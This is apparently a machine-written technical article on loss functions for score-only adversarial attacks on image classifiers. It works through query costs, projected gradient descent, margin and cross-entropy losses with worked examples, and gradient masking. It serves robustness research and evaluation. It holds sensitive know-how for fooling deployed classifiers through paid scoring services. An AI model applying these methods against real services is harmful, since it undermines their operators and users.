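# Loss functions for targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on classifiers with score-only access

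## Classifier scores, attack goals and the cost of a query

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but receives a different label. Most of the research concerns images. The attacker takes a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly and makes small changes to the pixel values until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that such inputs exist for image classifiers. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed the label given by a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

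The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel. Many deployed classifiers, however, return only a score for each class. An attacker with this score-only access submits an input, reduces the scores to a single number called the attack loss, and looks for a change to the input that lowers it. Different attack goals require different losses. Each reading of the scores requires a query, so much of the research concerns how to make better use of each one.

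### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network passes this list through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one raw number for each class, the logit. Write $Z(x)_k$ for the logit of class $k$ on input $x$, and $K$ for the number of classes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

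$$F(x)_k = \frac{\exp(Z(x)_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(Z(x)_i)}$$

Softmax converts logits into positive probabilities that sum to 1. If a network with three classes produces logits of 5, 3 and 0, their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Logits of 105, 103 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax also preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted class has both the largest logit and the largest probability.

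### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $x_0$ be the original image and $x$ the altered one. For $x$ to be an adversarial example, it must be close to $x_0$, and the classifier must give it the kind of wrong label the attacker wants.

Researchers usually measure closeness with a norm, a single number for the size of the perturbation $\delta = x - x_0$. Two norms dominate work on score-only attacks:

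$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ on it lets every value in the image move by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, and a limit on it allows a few large changes or many small ones. A change can be small in the $\ell_\infty$ norm but large in the $\ell_2$ norm. If an attacker shifts all 268,203 values of a 299×299 colour image by 0.05, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.05 and the $\ell_2$ norm is about 26. If the attacker changes only one value, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1.

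Carlini and Wagner point out that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the norm-limited setting a highly limited picture of real threats. They still defend it as a test, arguing that a classifier that fails under these tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

The attacker can fix the limit $\varepsilon$ in advance and look for any adversarial example within it. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 attack methods, formulates score-based attacks this way. The attacker can instead look for the smallest perturbation that works. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early score-only attack, does this by minimising the squared Euclidean distance plus a weighted attack loss.

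An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier predicts any class other than the original one. A targeted attack succeeds only when it predicts a class the attacker chose beforehand. Experiments generally begin with images that the classifier gets right, so the original class is also the correct one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted task is harder. It can also be more informative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used random target classes on ImageNet because some of its classes are so similar that confusing them is a minor error, as when a German shepherd is classified as a Doberman.

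Results for targeted attacks depend on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones in principle, but less consistently so in practice. Many untargeted attacks lower confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise confidence in another class, and Carlini and colleagues note that these goals are not simply opposites. Running a targeted attack on every wrong class in turn sometimes gives better results than a single untargeted run.

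### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its architecture and weights. The attacker can therefore compute the logits, any loss built from them, and the exact gradient of that loss, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input value.

With score-only access, the attacker can choose any input, read its scores and compute the attack loss from them. Those scores aren't enough to compute the loss's gradient, because they carry no information about the scores at nearby points. Label-only access provides even less information, since the attacker learns only the predicted class. A number computed from the label alone stays constant until the label changes, so it can't measure an attack's progress before then. Carlini and colleagues describe label-only attacks as much slower for this reason, since they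 need many more queries.

Papers usually call the last two "score-based" and "decision-based" black-box attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still uses this division, and concentrates on score-based attacks because they are generally stronger and harder to defend against. Transfer attacks are a separate family, in which the attacker attacks a substitute network and hopes that the result also fools the real one.

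### Projected gradient descent and its missing step

The standard attack with full access is projected gradient descent. It repeats three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at the current image.
2. Move every input value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. Only the sign of each slope matters here.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Under a largest-change limit this is simple clipping: any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the edge of its range, and any value outside 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest valid one.

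In symbols, with $L$ for the attack loss and $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla L(x^{(t)})\right)\right)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the same procedure but write a plus where this formula has a minus, because they raise the network's training loss instead of lowering an attack loss. They also gave the main argument for trusting this procedure. For each of several test images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points inside the permitted region. The final losses clustered tightly, and no run found a much better solution than the others. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, though an isolated better solution that such attacks cannot reach remains possible.

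An attacker with score-only access can carry out steps two and three, since both are arithmetic on an image the attacker already holds, but can't compute the gradient in step one directly. That computation uses backpropagation, in which the chain rule carries slopes from the output back through each layer to the input. It requires the weights and the intermediate values, which the scores don't provide. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes the two usual ways around this. The attacker can estimate the gradient from the scores at slightly altered copies of the image and then proceed as before. Alternatively, the attacker can use random search, which needs no gradient, by trying a random change and keeping it if the attack loss falls.

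### The price of a gradient, one coordinate at a time

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is the one in calculus textbooks. Nudge a single input value up by a tiny amount $h$, read the loss, nudge it down by the same amount, read the loss again, and divide the difference by $2h$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ stands for a change to the $i$-th value alone. Chen and colleagues used $h = 0.0001$. The estimate is accurate, and its error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$ until rounding error takes over. But the attacker needs a separate estimate for every value.

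Chen and colleagues calculated the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Its inputs measure 299×299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in total, so at two queries per value a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. They put one evaluation of the network at tens of milliseconds on a graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds each, run one after another, the queries for one gradient would take about three hours, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients. Changing each value in only one direction would roughly halve the count, to 268,204, but make the estimate less accurate. Shrinking the image reduces the count further, but a 64×64 colour image still needs 24,576 queries per gradient, which is too many.

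Commercial services charge for these queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Clarifai's image-screening service, which at the time charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, estimating a single gradient one coordinate at a time for a 299×299 image would cost nearly $1,300, and a hundred steps of projected gradient descent would cost well over $100,000.

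Most of these queries add precision that the attack doesn't need. Step two uses only the signs of the gradient, and Chen and colleagues observe that a successful attack rarely needs an accurate gradient. Their method updates a small batch of coordinates at a time, 128 in their implementation, without first estimating the full gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. Their targeted attack on an Inception-v3 network needed a median of 11,550 queries in total, about one forty-sixth of the number the naive method uses to estimate its first gradient.

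### Query budgets and success rates

That median is one of several figures researchers use to compare attacks. They first set the query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker may submit. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes this budget in its definition of an attack. The attacker receives a correctly classified image, a limit on the perturbation and a budget of $n$ queries. The attack succeeds if, within the budget, it finds a permitted image that changes the margin loss (the gap between two class scores) from positive to negative.

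The success rate is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds. The median query count is the number of queries a typical attack uses, and some papers also give the average. Zheng and colleagues report all three, and count an attack as better when its success rate is higher and both query counts are lower. They found that images far from the classifier's decision boundary took more queries with every attack they tried. A few such images raise the average but barely change the median, so the two can differ widely.

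Ilyas and colleagues drew 1,000 random ImageNet test images, gave each a random target class, limited the largest pixel change to 0.05, and capped each run at a million queries. Their attack reached the target on 99.2% of the images. The median of 11,550 queries applies to those conditions, and an untargeted goal or a looser limit on pixel change would lower it. A larger query budget lets slow runs finish, which raises the success rate. If the median covers only successful runs, it can rise too, making the attack look less efficient even though it solved more images.

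Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that gradient attacks with full access to the model generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations on common image benchmarks, while black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries, and more than 100,000 is not unusual. They advise plotting success against the number of iterations to check that the curve has flattened. If it is still rising when the query budget runs out, the success rate depends partly on the size of the budget.

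### Why test without gradients

One reason to study score-only attacks is that real attackers may have to query a paid service without seeing the model's weights. These attacks can also help researchers who do have the weights. As Carlini and Wagner explain, a successful attack puts an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, but a weak attack gives a bound too loose to be useful. Gradient-based attacks can be weak because the gradients are bad, which has little to do with how robust the classifier is.

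This is called gradient masking. A defence might insert an operation that has no usable derivative, add randomness, or run a computation so deep that the gradients vanish or explode. Gradient descent then stalls, and the classifier appears robust even though adversarial examples are as close to its inputs as before. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, using attacks designed to get around gradient masking.

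Score-only attacks can help detect gradient masking because they don't use the model's gradients. An attacker with full access can do everything a score-only attacker can, so a gradient-based attack should do better. When it does worse, Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence of masking, and they recommend comparing the attacks on individual images as well as on average. This comparison has become routine. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences, combines several gradient-based methods with Square Attack, a score-only attack based on random search. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that its defence had about the same accuracy under AutoAttack as under a purely gradient-based attack, which suggests that the gradients were not masked.

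It is less clear how far the check can be trusted. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats black-box attacks as unaffected by gradient masking, but Carlini and colleagues were more cautious. A defence that thresholds its outputs can leave a score-based attack with no changes in score to measure. In 2019, the models that most often defeated gradient-free attacks were randomised, so their scores varied between queries on the same input.

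## Attack losses built from logits and probabilities: what the algebra shows

When a score-only attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the attacker may have chosen a loss that barely changes when the scores do. The attacker can identify some of these losses algebraically before submitting any queries.

Here $y$ is the original class and $t$ is the target class. Class $k$ has logit $z_k$ and softmax probability $p_k$. The strongest rival class, $r$, is the highest-scoring class other than $y$ in an untargeted attack, or other than $t$ in a targeted one. All logarithms are natural.

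### Four losses, each with two forms

Most attack losses are variations on four quantities, and the attacker tries to lower whichever one they choose.

| Loss | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | $p_y$ | $-p_t$ |
| Cross-entropy | $\log p_y$ | $-\log p_t$ |
| Probability margin | $p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k$ | $\max_{k \neq t} p_k - p_t$ |
| Logit margin | $z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$ | $\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t$ |

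The name "cross-entropy" comes from training, where a network learns by lowering $-\log p_y$ on its training images. An untargeted attacker instead lowers $\log p_y$, and a targeted attacker lowers $-\log p_t$, as if $t$ were the correct label. Some papers, such as *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), write these losses as quantities to maximise, which reverses every sign.

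A margin drops below zero exactly when the attack succeeds. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, list this as an advantage of the margin loss, since its sign tells the attacker whether the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. If a three-class classifier gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first class is the original, the attack has failed because that class still leads. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the attack has succeeded, even though $\log p_y$ is higher than in the first case.

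The maximum in the targeted margin must cover every class except the target, as Zheng and colleagues write it. Yin and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the original class instead, probably by mistake. Taken literally, it would reach zero as soon as the target scored above every class except the original, even if the original class was still far ahead.

### Why probabilities are enough for the Carlini–Wagner margin

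Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses for targeted attacks and settled on the logit margin. An attacker with full access can read the logits directly, but many services return only probabilities. That turns out not to matter. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}$$

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

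$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$$

The attacker can't recover any single logit, but can compute every difference between logits, and therefore any loss that depends only on those differences. The highest-scoring rival class is the same whether the attacker ranks by logit or by probability.

ZOO, the 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, uses this form of the margin. Its targeted and untargeted losses are

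$$\max\left\{\max_{k \neq t} \log p_k - \log p_t,\ -\kappa\right\} \qquad\quad \max\left\{\log p_y - \max_{k \neq y} \log p_k,\ -\kappa\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant, zero or larger, that sets how far below zero the loss can go. Chen and colleagues present this as a new loss inspired by the Carlini–Wagner one. For a softmax classifier that returns exact probabilities, it is the Carlini–Wagner loss, equal to it at every input.

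### Gradients with respect to the logits

By the chain rule, the gradient of any of these losses with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\, \nabla_x z_k$$

The choice of loss affects only the weights $\partial L / \partial z_k$, because the factors $\nabla_x z_k$ come from the network and are the same for every loss. Carlini and Wagner offer some evidence that the logits change steadily during an attack. They found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, along straight lines from original images to their adversarial versions, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). If the logits behave like this, a loss that goes flat generally does so because of its weights.

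To find the weights, differentiate the log-probability. The derivative of $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$ with respect to $z_j$ is $e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$, which is $p_j$. So

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j} = [j = k] - p_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = p_k\left([j = k] - p_j\right)$$

where $[j = k]$ equals 1 when $j$ and $k$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. The rest is subtraction. In the table, the "own class" is $y$ for an untargeted loss and $t$ for a targeted one, and $m$ stands for the current value of the probability margin in that row.

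| Loss | Weight on own class | Weight on strongest rival | Weight on any other class $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_y$ | $p_y(1 - p_y)$ | $-p_y p_r$ | $-p_y p_j$ |
| $\log p_y$ | $1 - p_y$ | $-p_r$ | $-p_j$ |
| $p_y - p_r$ | $p_y(1 - m)$ | $-p_r(1 + m)$ | $-m p_j$ |
| $z_y - z_r$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| $-p_t$ | $-p_t(1 - p_t)$ | $p_t p_r$ | $p_t p_j$ |
| $-\log p_t$ | $-(1 - p_t)$ | $p_r$ | $p_j$ |
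| $p_r - p_t$ | $-p_t(1 + m)$ | $p_r(1 - m)$ | $-m p_j$ |
| $z_r - z_t$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $0$ |

A positive weight means that lowering that logit lowers the loss. The weights in each row sum to zero because raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

### Where each loss goes flat

An untargeted attack usually starts from an image that the classifier gets right with high confidence, so $p_y$ is close to 1. Under $\log p_y$, the weight on the original class is $1 - p_y$, and the other weights are the remaining probabilities, which also sum to $1 - p_y$. All the weights are therefore close to 0, and so is the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient can become exactly zero on a computer. They found a CIFAR-10 model where this happened for almost every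 input value. Dividing all the model's logits by a constant doesn't change its predictions, but it restored the gradient and let the attack run properly.

If the original class leads by a logit margin of $M$, then the loss $\log p_y$ lies between $-(K-1)e^{-M}$ and 0. With 1,000 classes and a margin of 20, this range is about two millionths wide, so the attacker could change the logits considerably and see almost no change in the loss.

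At the start of a targeted attack, when $p_t$ is close to 0, cross-entropy gives the target class a weight of $-(1 - p_t)$, or nearly $-1$. The other classes are weighted by their probabilities, so if $p_y$ is close to 1, the original class has a weight of nearly $+1$ and the rest have almost none. These weights are nearly the same as those of the targeted logit margin. On a confidently classified image, cross-entropy therefore gives a targeted attacker almost the same gradient as the logit margin, but gives an untargeted attacker almost no gradient.

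Targeted cross-entropy goes flat as $p_t$ approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies transfer attacks, in which a large margin on the substitute network may help to fool the real one, and shows that cross-entropy stops widening the margin after a certain point. A score-only attacker who stops at the first success rarely reaches that point. With two classes, the target overtakes the other class at $p_t = 0.5$, where the weight is still half its original size.

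The logarithm in the targeted cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_t$, cancels the factor $p_t$ in its gradient, so the gradient isn't tiny near the original image, as Carlini and Wagner argued it was. They said it matches the gradient of $p_t$, but that is true of another of their candidates, $\max(0.5 - p_t, 0)$, whose weights all contain the factor $p_t$. (As printed, their cross-entropy candidate also has the wrong sign for an attacker who minimises the loss.) The algebra fits their success rates better than their explanation does. Cross-entropy reached the target every time, while $\max(0.5 - p_t, 0)$ often failed on hard targets.

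The probability margin goes flat at the start in both its forms. When $p_y$ is close to 1, so is $m$, and every weight in those rows is close to zero. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), which proposes this margin for attacks with full access, describes its gradient as a weighted combination of the two cross-entropy gradients. The table confirms this:

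$$\nabla(p_y - p_r) = p_y\, \nabla \log p_y + p_r\, \nabla(-\log p_r)$$

The paper concludes from the combination that the probability margin is more effective than the logit margin, but the identity alone can't establish this. On a confidently classified image, both terms are nearly zero, because $p_y$ multiplies a nearly zero gradient and $p_r$, which is itself nearly zero, multiplies a gradient that is not small.

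### A worked example

If a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 8, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.9924, 0.0067 and 0.0009. The first class is the original class, and the third is the target for the targeted losses. One change lowers the first logit by 0.5, to 7.5. A separate change, starting from the same logits, raises the third by 0.5, to 1.5.

| Loss | Logits (8, 3, 1) | Logits (7.5, 3, 1) | Logits (8, 3, 1.5) |
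|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted raw probability | 0.9924 | 0.9875 (−0.0049) | 0.9918 (−0.0006) |
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.0076 | −0.0125 (−0.0049) | −0.0082 (−0.0006) |
| Untargeted probability margin | 0.9857 | 0.9766 (−0.0091) | 0.9851 (−0.0006) |
| Untargeted logit margin | 5 | 4.5 (−0.5) | 5 (no change) |
| Targeted raw probability | −0.0009 | −0.0015 (−0.0006) | −0.0015 (−0.0006) |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 7.0076 | 6.5125 (−0.4951) | 6.5082 (−0.4994) |
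| Targeted probability margin | 0.9915 | 0.9861 (−0.0054) | 0.9903 (−0.0012) |
| Targeted logit margin | 7 | 6.5 (−0.5) | 6.5 (−0.5) |

Lowering the first logit reduces the untargeted logit margin by 10% but changes the untargeted cross-entropy by only 0.0049. The targeted cross-entropy changes by almost exactly as much as the targeted logit margin.

The raw probability and the cross-entropy are nearly interchangeable in the untargeted rows, because the logarithm of a number close to 1 is roughly that number minus 1. In the targeted rows they differ by a factor of more than 800.

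Raising the third logit leaves the untargeted logit margin at 5, because the second class still has the highest logit among the incorrect classes. The untargeted cross-entropy falls because it depends on all the classes. This sensitivity could help if the third class turned out to be the easiest to reach, though here the change is tiny.

The targeted probability margin has a more serious problem that the table doesn't show. Suppose the attacker raises the *second* logit by 0.5, which does nothing to help the third class win. The targeted probability margin falls by 0.0043, more than three times as much as when the attacker raises the target's logit by 0.5. This happens because raising the second logit lowers the first class's probability, and at this stage that drop is larger than any change in the target's probability. The targeted logit margin stays at 7, and the targeted cross-entropy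 rises by 0.0043, correctly indicating a small step backwards.

### Is the logarithm essential?

Chen and colleagues wrote that the logarithm was essential to their attack because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and taking logarithms reduces that dominance without changing the order of the classes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) use the same loss and give the same reason in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*.

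For a loss made from a single probability, the claim is too strong. The derivative of a logarithm gives

$$\nabla_x \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_x p$$

Since $1/p$ is positive, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. If the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient component, as in projected gradient descent with a limit on the largest pixel change, the two losses produce the same step. Random search, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) use in *Square Attack*, also behaves the same with either loss, because $\log p_y$ falls whenever $p_y$ does. For a single probability, the logarithm matters in only a few ways.

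**Step size.** In the worked example, $p_t$ is 0.0009, so taking the logarithm makes the targeted gradient about 1,100 times longer. When $p_t$ reaches 0.5, taking the logarithm only doubles the gradient's length. An attacker who moves in proportion to the gradient would need a very different step size for each loss, and with raw probability would have to keep adjusting it. Chen and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This cancels a constant factor almost completely, but a factor that changes during the attack still has some effect.

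A score-only attacker estimates slopes from probes, which are inputs perturbed by a small but finite amount. Over that distance, the log-probability and raw-probability losses can curve differently. Suppose $p_t$ is 0.0009, and one probe multiplies it by 7.4 while another divides it by 7.4. The log-probability changes by 2 in each direction, but the raw probability rises by 0.0058 or falls by 0.0008. Averaging raw-probability changes over many such probes therefore gives much more weight to the probes that raise $p_t$, so the two losses can produce different estimated directions even though their true gradients are parallel.

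**Rounding.** If a service rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, it would return 0.99 for the first class in all three columns of the worked example. Taking the logarithm can't recover the digits lost to rounding.

ZOO minimizes the squared distance from the original image plus a constant $c$ times the attack loss. Scaling the loss gradient therefore changes the balance between the two terms, and with it the direction of the combined step. Carlini and Wagner found that no single value of $c$ suits a loss whose slope varies widely. They measured an average slope of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to get the attack moving is then about a million times too large by the end, when the attack moves quickly towards the target and does little to limit the distance. With $\max(0.5 - p_t, 0)$, their search chose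 an average $c$ of $10^6$. The logit margin's weights never change, so one moderate $c$ can work throughout the attack.

But the logarithm does change the gradient's direction in ZOO's loss, which compares two probabilities. The logarithm gives the two compared classes weights of $+1$ and $-1$. Without it, the weights are those of the probability margin, which are small, unequal and spread over other classes too. In the worked example, those weights favored raising the wrong class over raising the target. The margins with and without the logarithm have parallel gradients only when there are two classes.

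Rounding is another reason to prefer the logarithm in this case. If the strongest rival has a probability of one in a million, and two probes on either side of the image differ by 0.00002 in logit margin, their probability margins differ by only about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so this difference is lost to rounding. The logarithmic margin is about 13.8, where neighbouring numbers are roughly a millionth apart, which is close enough to preserve the difference. The benefit comes from taking the logarithm of the *rival's* small probability, since the logarithm of $p_y$ alone would still be stuck near zero.

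So Chen and colleagues had good reasons to use logarithms in their own loss, but their argument about a dominant class doesn't apply to an untargeted attack on $p_y$ alone. There, the dominant class is the only one in the loss, and the logarithm barely changes anything.

### When the strongest rival changes

Both margins contain a maximum, and the class that attains it can change during an attack. In the worked example, raising the third logit from 1 to 3 leaves the untargeted logit margin at 5. Above 3, the third logit becomes the maximum, and the margin falls by as much as that logit rises. The loss is continuous at this point, but its gradient jumps because the weight of $-1$ moves from the second class to the third.

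When the attacker estimates a slope near a changeover, the estimate mixes the slopes on the two sides. Suppose the logits are 8, 3 and 3. The untargeted logit margin is 4.9 if a probe raises the second logit by 0.1 and 5.0 if a probe lowers it by 0.1. The attacker would estimate a slope of $-0.5$, although the true slope is $-1$ when the logit rises and 0 when it falls. This does little harm because raising either rival lowers the loss, so the attacker can pick one and continue.

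A tie between the leading classes is more awkward in a targeted attack. With logits of 5, 5 and 1 and the third class as the target, the margin is 4. Lowering only the first logit leaves the margin at 4 because the second class is still that far ahead of the target. The attacker has to lower both leaders or raise the target, and a random change that lowers one leader and raises the other increases the loss.

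Cross-entropy handles this tie more smoothly. Rearranging its formula gives

$$-\log p_t = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i} - z_t$$

which resembles the targeted logit margin with a soft version of the maximum. Until the target takes the lead, cross-entropy is larger than the margin by at most $\log K$, or about 6.9 with 1,000 classes. At logits of 5, 5 and 1 its weight on each leader is about 0.495, so lowering either one lowers the loss.

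### The confidence parameter and the flat region

The constant $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's loss limits how far the attacker pushes after the label has changed:

$$\max\left\{\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t,\ -\kappa\right\}$$

This loss equals the ordinary targeted logit margin while the target trails, and stays at $-\kappa$ once the target leads by $\kappa$, however much further the target's logit rises. A lead of $\kappa$ in logits means that the target is at least $e^{\kappa}$ times as probable as its strongest rival, so $\kappa = 1$ requires a ratio of about 2.7 and $\kappa = 5$ about 148. For the probability margin, a $\kappa$ of 1 or more would have no effect because, as *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) notes, that margin always lies between $-1$ and 1.

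With $\kappa = 0$ the attacker has no reason to go beyond the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that such examples are fragile because a slight further change may restore the original label. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ for their main attacks and, according to Chen and colleagues, suggested larger values for transfer attacks. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) tested values of 0.01, 1 and infinity, the last of which removes the limit.

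In the flat region every probe returns the same attack loss, so a score-only attacker would estimate a gradient of zero for it. This doesn't affect an attacker who stops at the first success with $\kappa = 0$, because they never search inside the region. An attacker looking for the smallest perturbation needs the flat region, because only the distance term still changes there, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the target's lead falls below $\kappa$ again. Cross-entropy has no flat region and keeps pushing the image past the boundary, which may be part of the reason Carlini and Wagner got larger perturbations from it than from the logit margin.

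Software libraries sometimes write the same loss differently. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses

$$\max\left\{\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t + \kappa,\ 0\right\}$$

This loss is Carlini and Wagner's plus $\kappa$, so it has the same gradients but a different zero point. With $\kappa = 5$, a target that already leads by 2 gives a loss of $-2$ in the original version and $+3$ in this one, so the attacker can't use the sign of this version to detect success. The losses in Zheng et al. and Yin et al., which cut the margin off at zero, correspond to $\kappa = 0$, where both versions agree and a successful attack gives a loss of exactly 0.

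### Subtracting one cross-entropy from another

The logit margin can also come from combining two cross-entropies. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, needed a targeted loss for a universal attack, which seeks one perturbation that works on many images. They took the cross-entropy for the original class and subtracted the cross-entropy for the target class. They maximise this difference, so with the sign reversed it is

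$$(-\log p_t) - (-\log p_y) = \log p_y - \log p_t = z_y - z_t$$

The sum over all classes appears in both terms and cancels. In the worked example, the two cross-entropies are 7.0076 and 0.0076, and their difference is 7, the gap between the first and third logits. Lowering this loss combines an untargeted and a targeted attack, and its weights on the two logits stay at $+1$ and $-1$ however confident the classifier is.

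The difference $z_y - z_t$ isn't quite a targeted margin, because a negative value shows only that the target scores higher than the original class, and some other class may score higher than both. Willmott and colleagues also describe a version for an attacker who doesn't know the true label. It replaces $y$ with the highest-scoring class other than the target, which makes it exactly the targeted logit margin.

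### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes no prediction, but it multiplies the logit margin by 10 and makes the probabilities more extreme. With logits of 80, 30 and 10, the first class's probability is so close to 1 that standard 64-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1, and its logarithm as 0. The second probability, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, can still be stored, so the attacker could recover the logit margin of 50 from unrounded scores. With a large enough multiplier, the second probability would be stored as 0.

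Croce and Hein warn that a classifier with an extreme scale could hide its gradients even from an attack on the logit margin. Their alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, divides the margin by another difference between logits. Write $z_{\pi_1}$ for the largest logit, $z_{\pi_2}$ for the second largest, and so on. With the sign reversed so that the attacker minimises it, the untargeted loss is

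$$\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to every logit cancels in both, so neither changes the loss. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant shared across classes, so a score-only attacker can compute the loss from them too. The loss lies between 0 and 1 while the classifier is correct and becomes negative when the predicted label changes.

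For the worked example, the loss is $5/7$, or 0.714. Lowering the first logit by 0.5 brings it down to 0.692. Raising the third logit by 0.5 takes it *up* to 0.769, although the same change leaves the logit margin alone and slightly lowers the cross-entropy. The weights explain this. While the original class leads, they are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = \frac{z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_3}}{(z_y - z_{\pi_3})^2} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\pi_2}} = \frac{-1}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\pi_3}} = \frac{z_y - z_{\pi_2}}{(z_y - z_{\pi_3})^2}$$

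The weight on the third-largest logit is positive, so lowering that logit helps the attacker. Croce and Hein intended this effect, which favours points where the original class and one rival are close together and the third class is well behind. But when the second and third classes tie, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is 1 and lowering the original class's logit doesn't change it until the attacker separates the two rivals.

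Croce and Hein's targeted version, again with the sign reversed, is

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The denominator was changed because the old one could make the loss constant. If the original class leads and the target is third, dividing $z_y - z_t$ by $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$ always gives 1. The new denominator needs a fourth class, so it can't be used in the three-class example. The numerator compares the target only with the original class, so the loss can be negative even when the targeted attack has failed. This happens, for example, when the original class has a logit of 3, the target 4 and another class 6.

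## Estimating a gradient from scores: what theory says about baselines

After choosing a loss, the attacker needs to estimate its gradient with respect to the image. Many attacks do this by changing all the input values at once in a random direction, measuring the loss, and combining the measurements from many such probes. Before combining them, the attacker subtracts a number called the baseline from each loss. A good baseline can reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of thousands without changing its average.

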